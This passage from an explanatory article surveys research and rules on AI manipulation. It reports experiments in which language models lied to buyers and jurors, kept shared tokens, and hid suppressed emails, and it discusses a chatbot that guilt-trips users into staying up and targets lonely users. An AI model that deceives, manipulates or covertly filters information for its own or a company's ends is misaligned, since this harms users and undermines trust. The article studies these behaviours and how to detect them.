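| Debating the false side of a question | Moving three jurors towards the falsehood |
| Contributing to a common fund | Keeping tokens for itself |
| Selling a product | Giving false or misleading answers to a buyer's questions |
| Rating candidates on a committee | Favouring a candidate it had a private tie to |
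| Sorting a user's email | Hiding messages on a topic that the company wanted to suppress |

The researchers scored manipulation by fixed rules, so the results did not depend on anyone's sense of what is manipulative. They ranked the models in each of the first five environments, using the scenarios that allowed manipulation. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling, and across the ten pairs of environments, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero.

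With only six models, each of these correlations is very uncertain. The environments also measure different things. Keeping tokens is selfish but need not influence anyone, and the committee score came from the model's private rating before any discussion. The average may be low partly because "manipulation" is a loose label for these behaviours. Either way, a good score in one environment is weak evidence of a good score in another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) similarly summarises Google DeepMind's studies as showing that success at manipulation in one domain does not predict success in another.

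The email task, which the researchers added later to check their predictions, is the most useful test of whether a prohibition works. A model's score is how much more often it hid messages on the suppressed topic than other messages. When the instructions explicitly allowed this, four models scored between 0.25 and 0.72. When the instructions forbade the model to let the topic affect its decisions, five of the six models scored below 0.06, but Llama 3.3 still scored about 0.20. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in almost every condition. A direct prohibition can work well for some models, at least when the forbidden act is as definite as hiding an email.

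In the bargaining task too, a real penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable nearly eliminated it in five models, though Llama again hardly changed. Rewording a goal without changing what the model stood to gain had little effect in the four environments where the researchers tried it. Zaman and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the reward or the structure of the task as well as the prompt.

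### What existing rules forbid

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

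The word "purposefully" suggests a test of intent, but according to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. The ban could therefore reach a chatbot that had learned the hurt reply even though no one wanted it to.

Harm is the harder condition to meet, since half an hour of lost sleep is unlikely to count as significant. The preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so the same reply every night might qualify if it left someone exhausted or isolated. To prove this, a regulator would need months of records and an estimate of how the person would have lived without the replies. Experiments cannot easily provide this evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that researchers cannot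 ethically cause significant harm to participants, so they measure smaller changes.

Developers' own rules focus more on means. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its 2025 versions list psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. In October 2025, OpenAI added that its models should support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

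Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. The hurt reply would be allowed only if the chatbot really were hurt and its hurt were relevant to whether the user should go to bed. To catch covert influence, the constitution adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

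Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines its manipulation threshold by effects. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro did not come close to the threshold. It used manipulative tactics more often than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help a simulated user decide, but it did not change real participants' minds significantly more. Under this rule, the increase in manipulative tactics was something to monitor and did not prevent release.

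| Rule | Intent | Means | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | An aim to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploiting a vulnerability | Distorted decisions and significant harm, actual or likely |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Pursuing an agenda of the model's own | Manipulation, hiding facts, selective emphasis | Isolation and emotional reliance |
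| Anthropic's constitution | Seeking engagement or reliance for its own sake | Exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reason | Not required |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Not required | Not required | Ability to cause large changes in belief and behaviour, with severe harm |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version dated 17 April 2026, classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) similarly assesses it as a dual-use capability, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This approach suits cases where someone uses a model to manipulate others. It is less suited to a chatbot that manipulates its own users because their reactions reward it, since the harm may be spread thinly over many ordinary conversations.

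### What one conversation can reveal

Some manipulation is visible in a single exchange. A seller's false answer about a known defect can be checked against the product's record, and most readers can recognise a threat or an invented deadline. An explicit guilt trip, such as the hurt reply, can also be identified from one exchange if the rule forbids the tactic regardless of its origin or result. Developers can filter out such replies or penalise them in training, although the low agreement between judges suggests this will be reliable only in clear cases. Growing dependence usually takes a longer conversation to detect, as the later turns in *CogManip* indicate.

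Detecting selective honesty requires comparing users, because each answer can look fine when a chatbot picks true facts to suit whoever is asking. An auditor could ask the same question while posing as people with opposite views, and check whether the chatbot gave them different evidence. Comparing users is also the only way to detect the targeting of vulnerable users, which standard tests missed in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a chatbot gives the hurt reply to 2% of goodbyes. It might do so at random, or it might give the reply every time to the loneliest 2% of its users and never to anyone else. A random sample with one goodbye from each user would show the same rate in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to group the conversations by user and have some measure of loneliness.

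Changes in tastes and habits may take months to appear. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service in the coming month. Suppose users of the companion chatbot say 20 hours. The company then randomly assigns half of them to a version that always says a plain good night and never gives a hurt reply. If this group spends 22 hours and the other spends 30, the hurt replies account for eight of the second group's ten extra hours, and something else caused the remaining two.

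Such a trial would also detect substitutes for forbidden tactics. A chatbot that is forbidden to express hurt but is still rewarded for long conversations could learn to answer every "good night" with a fascinating question. A list of forbidden tactics is unlikely to include such questions, but the trial would show that people were staying up later than they wanted. The company would then have to decide whether to forbid the questions or stop rewarding long conversations.
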